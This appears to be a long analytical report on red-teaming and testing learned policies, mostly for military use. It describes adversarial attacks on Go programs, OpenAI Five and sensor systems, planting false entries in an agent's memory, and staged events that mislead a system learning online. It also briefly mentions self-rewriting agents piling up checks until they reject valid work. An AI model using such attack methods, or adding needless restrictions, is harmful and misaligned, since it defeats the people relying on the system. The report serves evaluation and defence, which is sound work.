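The invented policy that defeated 99 kinds of attack and always lost to the hundredth had a high average score, but an opponent who found the hundredth attack could beat it every time. If the test had left out that attack, the score would have been perfect. Game theorists measure this weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against the policy than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a large game, and a successful attack gives only a lower limit, because a better attack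 may exist.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared exploitability with results in direct play in a competitive card game. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its actions without looking ahead. Rubin built an agent that compares possible plans for each turn against guesses at the opponent's hidden cards. One version won 50.5 per cent of its games against ByteRL, so the two seemed equally good. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against a frozen copy of each program. The attacker's win rate settled at 90.1 per cent against ByteRL, but only 61.9 per cent against the agent that looked ahead. The two tests used slightly different versions of that agent, because the attacked version knew which cards were in its opponent's deck and the version in the direct match did not. The 28-point difference is still far too large to ignore, and the direct match did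 not reveal it.

### Training an opponent against one frozen policy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a method that works in outline for any game or simulator:

1. The researchers freeze the policy and give the attacker a copy to query. The attacker can present any situation and see the policy's response, but cannot read the network's internal values.
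2. A new network starts with random values and plays repeatedly against the frozen policy. It learns only from its own moves, because its purpose is to beat the policy and not to imitate it.
3. Before each move, the attacker looks ahead and uses the copy to predict the replies.
4. Training starts against an early, weak version of the policy and moves to a stronger one whenever the attacker wins often enough.

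In self-play both sides keep changing, so a mistake may disappear before the other side learns to exploit it. A frozen policy makes the same mistake every time, so the attacker only needs to learn how to cause it, which can be much easier than learning to play well.

### KataGo and its repairs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups. Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo with its look-ahead switched off. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

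Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program and found a worse weakness. The new attacker induced KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which they judge KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

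Amateurs can beat this attacker, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. An Elo rating would hide such a cycle.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the old attacker won almost no games, but after further training it won 47 per cent against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked later versions and tried two repairs of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

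| Version attacked | Repair | Successful new attack | Attacker's wins | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Rule against early passing | Ring | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | Ring, varied | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
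| Research version | Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, varied | 81% | 512 |
| Research version | Different kind of network | Ring, varied | 78% | 65,536 |

In the nine-round repair, each new version played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. This attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender and won 81 per cent of games.

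The repairs did make attacks harder. When the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the fresh attacker won only 4 per cent of games. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent at 65,536 positions, but training it took 26 per cent as much computing as training the defender. To a human player, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to handle. The program learned to handle the rings it met in training but not rings in general, so replaying an old attack is a poor test of a repair.

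Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but later work has found similar weaknesses elsewhere. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked some of an agent's actions in small poker games and other tasks. Targeted blocking did 2.2 times as much harm as random blocking in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with more training. The military equivalent would be an enemy who jams a radio link only when the policy depends on it most.

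### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

People can also find such weaknesses without training a program. In April 2019, the program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether such strategies could beat it too.

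*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, probably in most cases because they were losing. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0 per cent.

OpenAI Five's 42 defeats came against only 29 teams, one of which won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team avoided large fights, attacked along separate routes and used invisibility to escape and strike buildings. OpenAI Five had not learned to deal with invisible opponents, and it was slow to defend the central structure of its base. A team with an even chance in each game would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten given games in a row, so this team had almost certainly found a method that worked most of the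 time.

OpenAI had switched off learning for the event (WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so a team could repeat whatever had worked. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats scripted game programs (GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*). His claim is fair, since players shared ideas online and more than 99 per cent of teams never won. But an opposing army needs only one unit to find a method that works and pass it on to the others.

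N0tail, one of the beaten champions, predicted that his team would take at least one game in five and would win very reliably if it could play 50 (Irpan, 2019). A skilled enemy would likewise use repeated encounters to learn how to beat a policy that never changes.

### AlphaStar's training league

A developer can also include the attackers in training. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players in 2019, according to Google DeepMind (2019). *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three kinds of agent in its training league:

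- *Main agents* play against themselves and everyone else in the league. They are the agents that the developers intend to use.
- *Main exploiters* play only against current and earlier main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* play against the whole league, to find weaknesses that many agents share.

The system periodically resets the exploiters to a version that has learned only from human games, so that they keep finding different attacks. Producing this variety takes a lot of computation. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that the league ran for 14 days with 16 specialised processors for each agent, and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

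The league improves on plain self-play, and Tseng and colleagues suggest similar methods as a possible remedy for Go programs. But the league can't replace an independent red team, because the main agents have trained against every attack that its exploiters found. A later project, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave each exploiter a specific goal. These exploiters were much better at spotting weaknesses, so the original kind had probably missed some.

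### The Marines and the cardboard box

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a well-known military story, about perception rather than tactics, from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers on DARPA's Squad X programme trained a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of the eight.

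This anecdote comes from a DARPA official, Phil Root, and there is no published data on the detector's normal accuracy or its false alarms. Scharre said it did not represent what such systems could do in 2023, and they have improved greatly since. It is useful for test design because the attack was easy. The Marines had no copy of the software and needed about a day, whereas the engineers had seen no sign of the problem in six days of ordinary walking.

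### Whether a real enemy could do this

The Go attacks may look unrealistic because an enemy would seldom have a copy of the policy and months to train against it. Access to the policy matters. When Wang and colleagues tried their KataGo attacker on two programs it had never played, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Failed experiments are also far more harmful to an enemy in a war, who loses aircraft and lives, than to an attacker playing Go.

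However, people have carried out some of these attacks without a computer's help. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. He also beat Leela Zero, which the automated attacker had rarely beaten. Other players have since repeated the ring attack against several programs. Tseng and colleagues report that an expert could also reproduce attacks on the repaired versions.

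Finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, but a person could use it once it was explained to them. An enemy who recovered one intact drone could search for weaknesses at home and send its pilots a page of instructions. The teams that beat OpenAI Five did not need a copy to study. The objection still helps in judging severity, because an attack that requires perfect timing and full knowledge of the software is less urgent than one a tired soldier can carry out.

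### Pentagon guidance and SABER

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends *adversarial testing*, which uses simulated enemies and AI to find weaknesses and assess their consequences. It advises testers to repeat the tests with varied attacks as they learn more about the system, and to check each layer of defence. It warns that the assumed enemy may not resemble the real one, that the work needs costly staff and equipment, and that repeated trials wear out vehicles. It also recommends that red teams continue after fielding. In the section on adversarial testing, the department sets no level of access, search budget or pass mark, so each programme has to choose its own.

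*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, recommends that the department give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of the enemy. This would make results easier to compare. But if contractors can train a policy against the shared enemy models, beating them is no longer evidence of how the policy would perform against an unfamiliar enemy, so the red team needs its own opponents.

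DARPA has a programme to build a model red team for battlefield AI. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, researchers have mostly tested attacks such as patterns that fool a camera, corrupted training data and model theft under well-controlled conditions, and the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine such attacks to cause real harm in battle.

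SABER's targets include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for the programme, the red team has to consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the system, so that DARPA can measure the effect of access. AFCEA, a defence electronics association, reports that the programme is planned to run for about two years in four stages.

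Varying the attackers' access is a good design for any red-team trial, but SABER's published examples concern sensors and software more than tactics. A policy could identify every aircraft correctly and still follow a retreating pair into an ambush, so a tactical policy needs its own trial.

### Running a trial

Take the invented policy that commands a company attacking a town. A trial could proceed as follows.

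1. **Freeze the system.** The developers hand over one version, including any scripted parts and safety limits. They may not change it during the trial.
2. **Choose the attackers.** The team includes officers who know the enemy's tactics, specialists who can train an opponent, and a few soldiers with no knowledge of AI. None of them has worked on the policy or will benefit if it passes.
3. **Set the access.** One group sees only the policy's behaviour in battle. A second can also read its documentation, and a third can query a copy without limit.
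4. **Set the budget.** The plan states the working days, simulated battles and computing available to each group. The Go attackers needed between 0.13 and 26 per cent of their targets' training compute, so a budget far below this range is weak even for a simulator as simple as Go.
5. **Define a defeat.** The attackers must use forces and weapons that the operating envelope allows. A loss counts if a competent human commander with the same information could have avoided it. The team reports a win that depends on a simulator error separately.
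6. **Search, then confirm.** The attackers search freely. When they find a promising attack, they write it down, and other testers run it in 100 fresh battles. Without this step, the attack that had been luckiest during the search would look too strong.
7. **Try it by hand.** Soldiers who did not discover the attack get one page of instructions and try to repeat it.

The team can supplement trained opponents with other tests. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quick method that searches for situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker. Testers can also play the policy's own side, such as a neighbouring company, but they then need a rule against sabotage. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), attackers that played as partners in a coin-collecting game reduced every team's score to zero by collecting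 nothing. When the researchers required the partner to act sensibly in its own interest, they found a real weakness in a cooking game, where the policy assumed that two players would always pass each other clockwise.

The trial might produce these invented findings.

| Attack | Defeats in 100 fresh battles | Access needed | Soldiers can repeat it | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feigned withdrawal into a minefield | 84 | Behaviour only | Yes | Company destroyed |
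| Exact sequence of small movements | 97 | Unlimited queries | No | Objective missed |
| False position reports from a captured radio | 6 | Documentation | Yes | Fire on a friendly unit |

The sequence of small movements succeeds most often but is the least urgent of the three attacks. The feigned withdrawal is almost as reliable, does more damage and needs no special knowledge. The radio attack seldom works, but in six cases it made the policy fire on a friendly unit, which the developers had claimed never happens. The report should list success, access and damage separately, because a single severity score would hide these differences.

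After a repair, the first team should return to try variations on its old attack, since most of the successful attacks on repaired versions of KataGo were new kinds of ring. A fresh team that doesn't know the old attack should also try, which keeps the developers from preparing for the first team's habits. Tseng and colleagues' experience supports using both teams. When they trained the ring attacker further, they got another ring, but they found the gift attack by starting from an early attacker that had not yet learned to use rings.

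### When the red team finds nothing

If the team reports no defeats, evaluators can make only a limited claim, such as "Three groups with these levels of access found no repeatable way to defeat this version in 20 working days and a million simulated battles." They cannot use this or any other deliberate search to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

In OpenAI Five's arena, for example, the first human victory came only after about 459 games. If OpenAI had stopped at 450, the zero-failure rule would have put the loss rate below 0.67 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The final rate was 0.58 per cent, so that limit would have been correct as an average over the teams that played, but useless for predicting the results of the team that won ten in a row.

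The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attack in 2022. A few months of directed search by a program that played Go badly revealed more about those weaknesses than three years of ordinary use by strong players.

Testers can measure how good a red team is at finding weaknesses by giving it policies with known faults, such as old versions from before a repair, without revealing which ones they are. Suppose teams find such a fault in 80 per cent of cases within the budget, and experts thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the new policy had a fault of similar difficulty. If the team then finds nothing, the chance that one remains is

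$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 17\%.$$

If teams find only 20 per cent of the known faults, a clean result lowers the chance only from 50 to 44 per cent, so it is very weak evidence. Even the better figure is optimistic if the known faults are easier to find than the unknown ones, which is likely because somebody has already found them.

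## Checking a claim that the system improves itself

An enemy who finds a reliable way to beat a frozen policy can keep using that method until somebody changes the policy. A system that learned from its own defeats would be harder to exploit. Several defence companies describe their products as learning from experience, but this can refer to four different processes, each of which needs different evidence.

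### Four processes called self-improvement

| Process | What changes | Who approves the change | Evidence of improvement on new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play before release | The policy's network, in simulation | Developers, who choose the version to release | Later versions do better against opponents and scenarios kept out of self-play |
| Retraining between versions | The network, and often its data, rewards or surrounding software | Engineers, then whoever authorises the release | The new version does better than the old one on held-out scenarios |
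| Online learning in the field | The network, during use | Nobody approves each change, though somebody approved the learning method | Copies saved during use do increasingly well on situations absent from that use |
| Keeping notes | A store of written lessons, while the language model stays the same | Often the agent itself, sometimes a person | The agent does better on new tasks with its notes than with an empty store |

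Only online learning and note-keeping can change a system's behaviour between missions without an engineer. A policy that trained for months against copies of itself might not change at all once it is on an aircraft. Engineers can retrain a system very quickly, as they did when they updated the Have Remy agents within hours, but people still decide what to change.

In all four cases, success on a repeated situation is weak evidence of general improvement. Suppose a policy loses to an ambush at a bridge, learns from the defeat and wins when testers replay the same ambush. It may have learned something about ambushes, or only about that bridge. Testers could find out by staging an ambush at a different bridge and another in a mountain pass.

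Some developers make the stronger claim of *recursive self-improvement*. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, reserves this term for lasting changes that improve how the system makes later improvements. A policy that updates itself by a fixed rule after every fight may get better at fighting without getting better at learning. Testers could check the stronger claim by giving an early and a late version of the system the same unfamiliar experience and measuring which improves more. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems uses the term more loosely, treating it as the same thing as online machine learning and "dynamic learning", so a contractor could fit that description with ordinary online learning.

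### Claims by military developers

Helsing's claim about its air-combat agent, Centaur, concerns self-play before release. Helsing (2025) said Centaur acquires "decades of virtual air combat experience in as little as 24 hours". Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* puts the total at more than 500,000 simulated flight hours, or about 57 years of continuous flying.

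These figures measure only the amount of training. The last 100,000 hours might have improved Centaur a great deal or hardly at all. Helsing also said that Centaur had "human-level capabilities" in complex missions, but its account of the two test flights includes no scores against the human pilot or earlier versions. Helsing could support the claim that Centaur improves itself by saving copies after one, six and 24 hours of training and testing all three against human pilots and other companies' agents. If the 24-hour copy beat the six-hour copy head to head but did no better against those other opponents, it might have learned only to exploit its predecessor.

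Lockheed Martin describes Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system for tracking threats and directing weapons against them, as a system that "learns from every mission". The process in Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) is retraining between versions:

1. The Navy downloads data from a mission and sends it to Lockheed Martin's AI centre.
2. Specialists analyse the data with the help of machine learning.
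3. They update the "weights" files, the numbers that determine how parts of the software behave.

An update now takes hours instead of weeks. The company and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship, which could bring learning close to real time, but they have not finished the equipment for it. A faster update helps against a new drone only if it also makes the system better, and the article gives no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after an update.

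To check an update meant to help the radar detect small drones, testers could run the old and new weights on the same recordings of drones like those in the update, drones of an unfamiliar design, and friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment. The Tornado that Patriot mistook for a missile shows why the friendly aircraft matter. Lockheed Martin says it has automated its testing using decades of performance data. Such tests should be good at detecting the loss of an old ability, but they are less informative about threats absent from that data. If learning moves on board, two ships with different experiences could end up with different versions, and testing one would not cover the other.

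Swarmer, which makes software for coordinating groups of drones, announced in 2026 that its technology had completed more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine. The company says the data "informs its machine-learning models". That could mean anything from weekly retraining to occasional use of old recordings, and the announcement does not compare versions. Combat data is valuable because it can include jamming and enemy behaviour that a simulator leaves out. But thousands of similar missions against similar defences may provide much less information about new situations than one would expect from the total.

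Smack Technologies, an American company that trains military planning models by reinforcement learning, is unusually open about how much people contribute. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, says in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance* that military experts watch a simulated war frame by frame and mark what would never happen. Engineers then correct the scenario and generate thousands of variations on it. Markoff, who left the Marines in 2017, adds that experts' knowledge goes out of date, so the company needs a steady supply of recent veterans. A fair test of a later Smack model would withhold whole starting scenarios from training, because a new variation on a scenario used in training is close to a repeated case.

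### Comparing an old version with a new one

Rapid updates create a general problem for testers. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns that frequent changes of configuration make it harder to draw general conclusions from particular tests. A direct comparison of versions can deal with much of this:

1. Freeze both versions. Save everything that affects behaviour, including the network, scripts, settings and written notes. Two agents with the same language model but different notes are different versions.
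2. Run both on the same held-out scenarios, with the same starting positions and random seeds where possible.
3. Add fresh scenarios and run both versions on those too. By the fifth release, developers may have tuned the system to the old test set, even without meaning to.
4. Report the results separately for routine, rare, new and ambiguous cases, and list the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one failed.

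The test needs to run both the old and new versions on the fresh scenarios, because a higher score from the new version alone could just mean that the scenarios were easier. A list of the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails is useful even when the totals are equal. If the new version passes 20 scenarios that the old one failed but fails 20 that it passed, the score stays the same, but a commander who relied on the system in those last 20 is worse off.

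In the following invented example, routine cases make up 95 per cent of the mix.

| Class | Share of cases | Old version, success | New version, success | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| Rare | 5% | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| All | 100% | 89.0% | 91.3% | +2.3 |

Suppose 95% of test cases are common and 5% are rare. If a new version of the system raises the success rate on common cases from 90% to 94% but lowers it on rare cases from 70% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from $0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 70 = 89.0$% to $0.95 \times 94 + 0.05 \times 40 = 91.3$%. A developer could truthfully report that the system has improved, although it now fails in most rare cases.

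Whether the new version is better depends on the mix of routine and rare cases and on how bad a failure is in each. In 1,000 missions, it would avoid 38 failures in routine cases but add 15 in rare ones. If a failure in a rare case is more than about two and a half times as bad as one in a routine case, the update does more harm than good. Even if both are equally bad, the old version is better once rare cases exceed about 12 per cent of missions. Their share could pass that level quickly if the routine cases come from peacetime patrols and the rare ones from war.

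A small test could easily miss the loss. Two hundred scenarios in the same proportions would include only ten rare ones. The old version would typically succeed in seven of those and the new version in four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testers should instead run both versions on a few hundred rare scenarios and apply the 5 per cent weight afterwards.

When a system learns during the test, testers also need to run a copy with learning switched off. If both versions do better later in the test, the tasks probably became easier. Testers should repeat the whole exercise with the experiences in a different order, because a system that encounters an ambush on the first day may learn different behaviour from one that encounters it on the last.

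### Forgetting and drift

One explanation for a result like the one in the table is *catastrophic forgetting*, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before. The network uses the same numbers for many tasks, so an adjustment that helps with one can damage another. A policy that flies routine patrols for a year gets thousands of corrections about patrols and perhaps none about missile attacks, so it could get worse at responding to those attacks.

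Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, describe the mechanism mathematically. They start with a system that no small change could make better at its old tasks. An update then moves it by a step $-\eta g$, where $g$ gives the direction and $\eta$ the size. For small steps, the error on the old tasks rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{\top} H g,$$

where $H$ measures how steeply that error rises in each direction. If the old tasks do not depend on the direction of the update, the formula gives no increase. Otherwise the harm grows with the square of the distance moved.

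This formula also shows how testers can miss *drift*, a gradual departure from the required performance. Suppose one update adds 0.1 percentage points to the error on rare cases, and nine more equal updates follow in the same direction. Ten updates cover ten times the distance of one, so the total increase in error is about 100 times as great, or 10 points. Yet the largest single increase, at the tenth update, is only 1.9 points. Testers who compared each version only with the one before it and tolerated a loss of 2 points would approve all ten. Testers also need to compare every version with the original release.

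Yu and colleagues measured forgetting in agents that handled airline, retail and telecom tasks. A program repeatedly rewrote each agent's workflow, the sequence of steps and instructions it follows, to correct failures on complex tasks. The researchers then also tested the agents on simple tasks. The program updated one group of agents without restrictions. For the other group, it also received a summary of what had made the original workflow successful, such as its main objectives and ways of avoiding errors.

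| Updates, with GPT-5.1 as the rewriting program | Simple tasks, success | Complex tasks, success |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 41.8% | 23.9% |
| With protection for earlier abilities | 52.8% | 33.4% |

Protection helped with both kinds of task, so in this experiment keeping old abilities did not require sacrificing new learning. The figures compare two updated versions, so they do not show how far either fell from its starting point. The unrestricted agents had accumulated extra checks, each a reasonable response to some failure, but together these checks made the workflow reject valid actions that were slightly unusual. A planning agent could go wrong in the same way if it added another check after every failed operation, until it could no longer organise a simple resupply in time.

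For neural networks, Yu and colleagues use a penalty on changes to important parameters:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{i,\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights and $F_i$ estimates its importance to earlier tasks. The estimate reflects only the situations in the data used to calculate it, so if the developers use a year of patrols, the method may give almost no protection to the weights that matter in a missile attack.

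### Agents that learn by keeping notes

Much of the recent evidence on learning from use comes from language-model agents with written memories. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested one such agent on 97 simulated banking requests. The agent attempted each request four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it wrote a lesson to its memory in the form "when this happens, do that", but the language model stayed unchanged.

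With Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, an agent with memory succeeded 1.6 times as often as one without when the only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 requests that the agent without memory never solved. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

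These are substantial gains, but the experiment repeated each request unchanged, so it mostly measures improvement on cases the agent had already seen. Even on these repeated requests, Mistral Large failed all four attempts at 62 of the 84 hard ones. In a further experiment, each model improved after reading the other's notes, but again on the same 97 requests. Tablan and colleagues could test generalisation with little extra work by building the notes on 60 requests and scoring the agent on the other 37.

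Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) found in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* that the best amount of memory for an agent depends on its language model. They condensed an agent's experience into 191 short guidelines. With all of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks. Stronger models kept benefiting as the list grew, but some other models did not. An armed force that replaces the language model in its planner therefore has to test the existing guidelines again with the new model.

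*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to testing new situations. It has 120 professional tasks, each with five different assignments, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. Later assignments build on knowledge from earlier ones. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments and passed all five assignments in 23.3 per cent of the tasks.

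These scores look worse than they are, because one failure blocks every later assignment on the ladder. An agent with a constant 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46 per cent of all assignments and finish 24 per cent of the ladders. An agent could therefore get these scores without learning anything from one assignment to the next. Allowing a second attempt after feedback raised the typical system's score by 5.3 points, but some of that gain comes simply from correcting the failed assignment.

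The benchmark lets testers separate learning from existing skill, because an agent can start partway up a ladder with the necessary files. Testers could compare an agent that starts at the fourth assignment with one that has worked through the first three. If both have the same files and the experienced agent does better, it has probably learned something useful for new work.

A system can also find the right note and fail to act on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on retrieval from evidence of better behaviour, and concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. A correct lesson can do harm when applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of programming error can enter the instructions for unrelated tasks through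 a shared memory. Similarly, a planner that lost aircraft south of a ridge might record a rule to always fly north of the ridge, then apply it to a rescue that only the southern route can reach in time.

### Learning from combat

Tablan and colleagues gave their agent perfectly reliable verdicts, which combat rarely provides. Suppose 100 drones fly bombing missions. Sixty return after hitting their targets, ten return after missing, and the enemy shoots down the other 30 before they can attack. If the system learns only from recordings stored on the drones that return, its training data contain 60 successes in 70 missions, a success rate of 86 per cent instead of the true 60 per cent. The data also contain no examples of the mistakes that led to the losses.

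Other outcomes arrive late. After an aircraft fires a long-range missile and turns away, it may take days to find out whether the missile hit anything, and by then the policy may have made thousands more decisions. A system that counts a lost radar track as a hit may learn to favour shots that make enemy aircraft dive out of radar coverage.

The system's own choices also determine what it can learn. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, but it could affect missions on any brown ground. It may also be permanent, because a vehicle that never drives on brown ground gets no evidence that most of it is safe. If 5 per cent of brown patches would trap a vehicle, and one bad experience teaches a vehicle to avoid them all, about 50 vehicles in a fleet of 1,000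 would start avoiding brown ground after the first patch they tried. Testers can look for such habits by sending a copy of the changed system across the ground it now avoids.

An enemy can also stage events for the system to learn from. Suppose a policy that learns online has records of 100 occasions when enemy fighters turned away, of which 40 were real retreats and 60 were traps. If it follows the more common outcome, it holds back. The enemy then stages 30 harmless retreats, using some fuel. Retreats now make up 70 of the 130 cases, or 54 per cent, so the policy starts to pursue and flies into the next trap. Checking the data for errors would not have helped, because every new record was accurate.

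Written memories have a similar weakness. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that attacks which planted false entries in an agent's memory succeeded 85 per cent of the time in tests against one existing memory method. The agent used a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might reject more of the entries. A red team should therefore have some time to influence what a system learns before trying to defeat it.

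### The Pentagon's case for and against dynamic learning

In September 2025 the Department of Defense described the challenges of dynamic learning as "not yet widespread". Its guidebook on autonomous systems warns that when a system can change its own algorithm while in use, test results provide "only a snapshot" of its performance and trustworthiness. Testers therefore have to evaluate both what the system can currently do and how well it adapts.

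The department lists drift and catastrophic forgetting among the risks. It expects more difficulty when the task is complex, when inputs vary widely, or when rare but very important situations do not come up in everyday use. A system is also harder to manage if testers cannot easily repeat earlier tests to measure the effect of a change.

It also describes a danger in refusing to use such systems. In a fast-changing battle, a trustworthy system that learned in the field could have a significant advantage over static systems "that behave predictably in response to enemy actions". The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row is a good example of how an opponent can exploit predictable behaviour.

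It is less clear that online learning would have stopped that team. Reinforcement learning usually needs an enormous number of examples, and ten defeats are very few. An agent that keeps notes can respond to a single defeat, but it may draw the wrong lesson. Armed forces can also become less predictable without learning in the field. They can alternate between several tested policies, or retrain overnight and test the new version before releasing it. Overnight retraining would still give the enemy a day to repeat a successful attack.

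If a programme chooses online learning, it has to test the learning process itself. Testers can start many identical copies, give each a different sequence of experiences, including misleading ones, and then freeze each copy and run a set of tests on it. Each sequence counts as one trial, however many battles it contains. Under the zero-failure rule, testers need 59 independent sequences with no harmful change to show that fewer than 5 per cent of sequences cause one. Most of the sequences and tests would have to be run in simulation.

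## Recognising an unfamiliar situation in use and handing it over

Any learned system will sometimes meet a situation that its training and testing did not cover. Developers can add a *detector*, a separate program that scores how unusual each situation is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. An alarm helps only if it comes in time and something better than the policy's own action is available.

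### Measuring unfamiliarity

The simplest detectors measure distance from the training data. The starting distances of 20 to 60 nautical miles that Dantas and colleagues used in training have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of about 11.5. A fight that starts at 80 miles is about 3.5 standard deviations from the average, further out than any fight in training. With many measurements, developers can use the *Mahalanobis distance*,

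$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $x$ holds the current measurements, $\mu$ their averages in training, and $\Sigma$ how much they vary and which ones rise and fall together. High speed at low altitude can then score as unusual even if high speed and low altitude are each common.

Another method uses an *ensemble*, several models trained on the same problem with different random starting values or different samples of the data. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. In the invented air-defence archive, the corridor policy and the speed policy agreed on all 1,000 contacts but disagreed on the stray helicopter, so an ensemble of the two would have raised an alarm. If training had produced two speed policies instead, they would have agreed to shoot down the friendly jet without raising an alarm.

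A third kind of detector predicts the next observation and compares it with the actual one. It can detect changes that a single observation would not show, but only after the system has acted.

### Too little experience or too little evidence

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of training experience, such as when an enemy missile has twice the range of any in training. More data could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the evidence itself, as with the two fighters that may be retreating or setting a trap. More training on the same radar picture won't remove it, but another observation might.

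An ensemble can help to separate the two. Suppose five models each estimate the probability $p_i$ that the fighters are really retreating, and the average estimate is $\bar{p}$. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) + \text{variance of } p_i.$$

| Five estimates (%) | Average | Total | Uncertain evidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
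| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 100, 50, 0 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The average is 70 per cent in both rows. In the first row, the models' outputs all indicate that the evidence is unclear, so the system should look for more. In the second, the outputs differ because the models learned different things from their training, and observing for longer with the same radar may not bring the outputs closer together.

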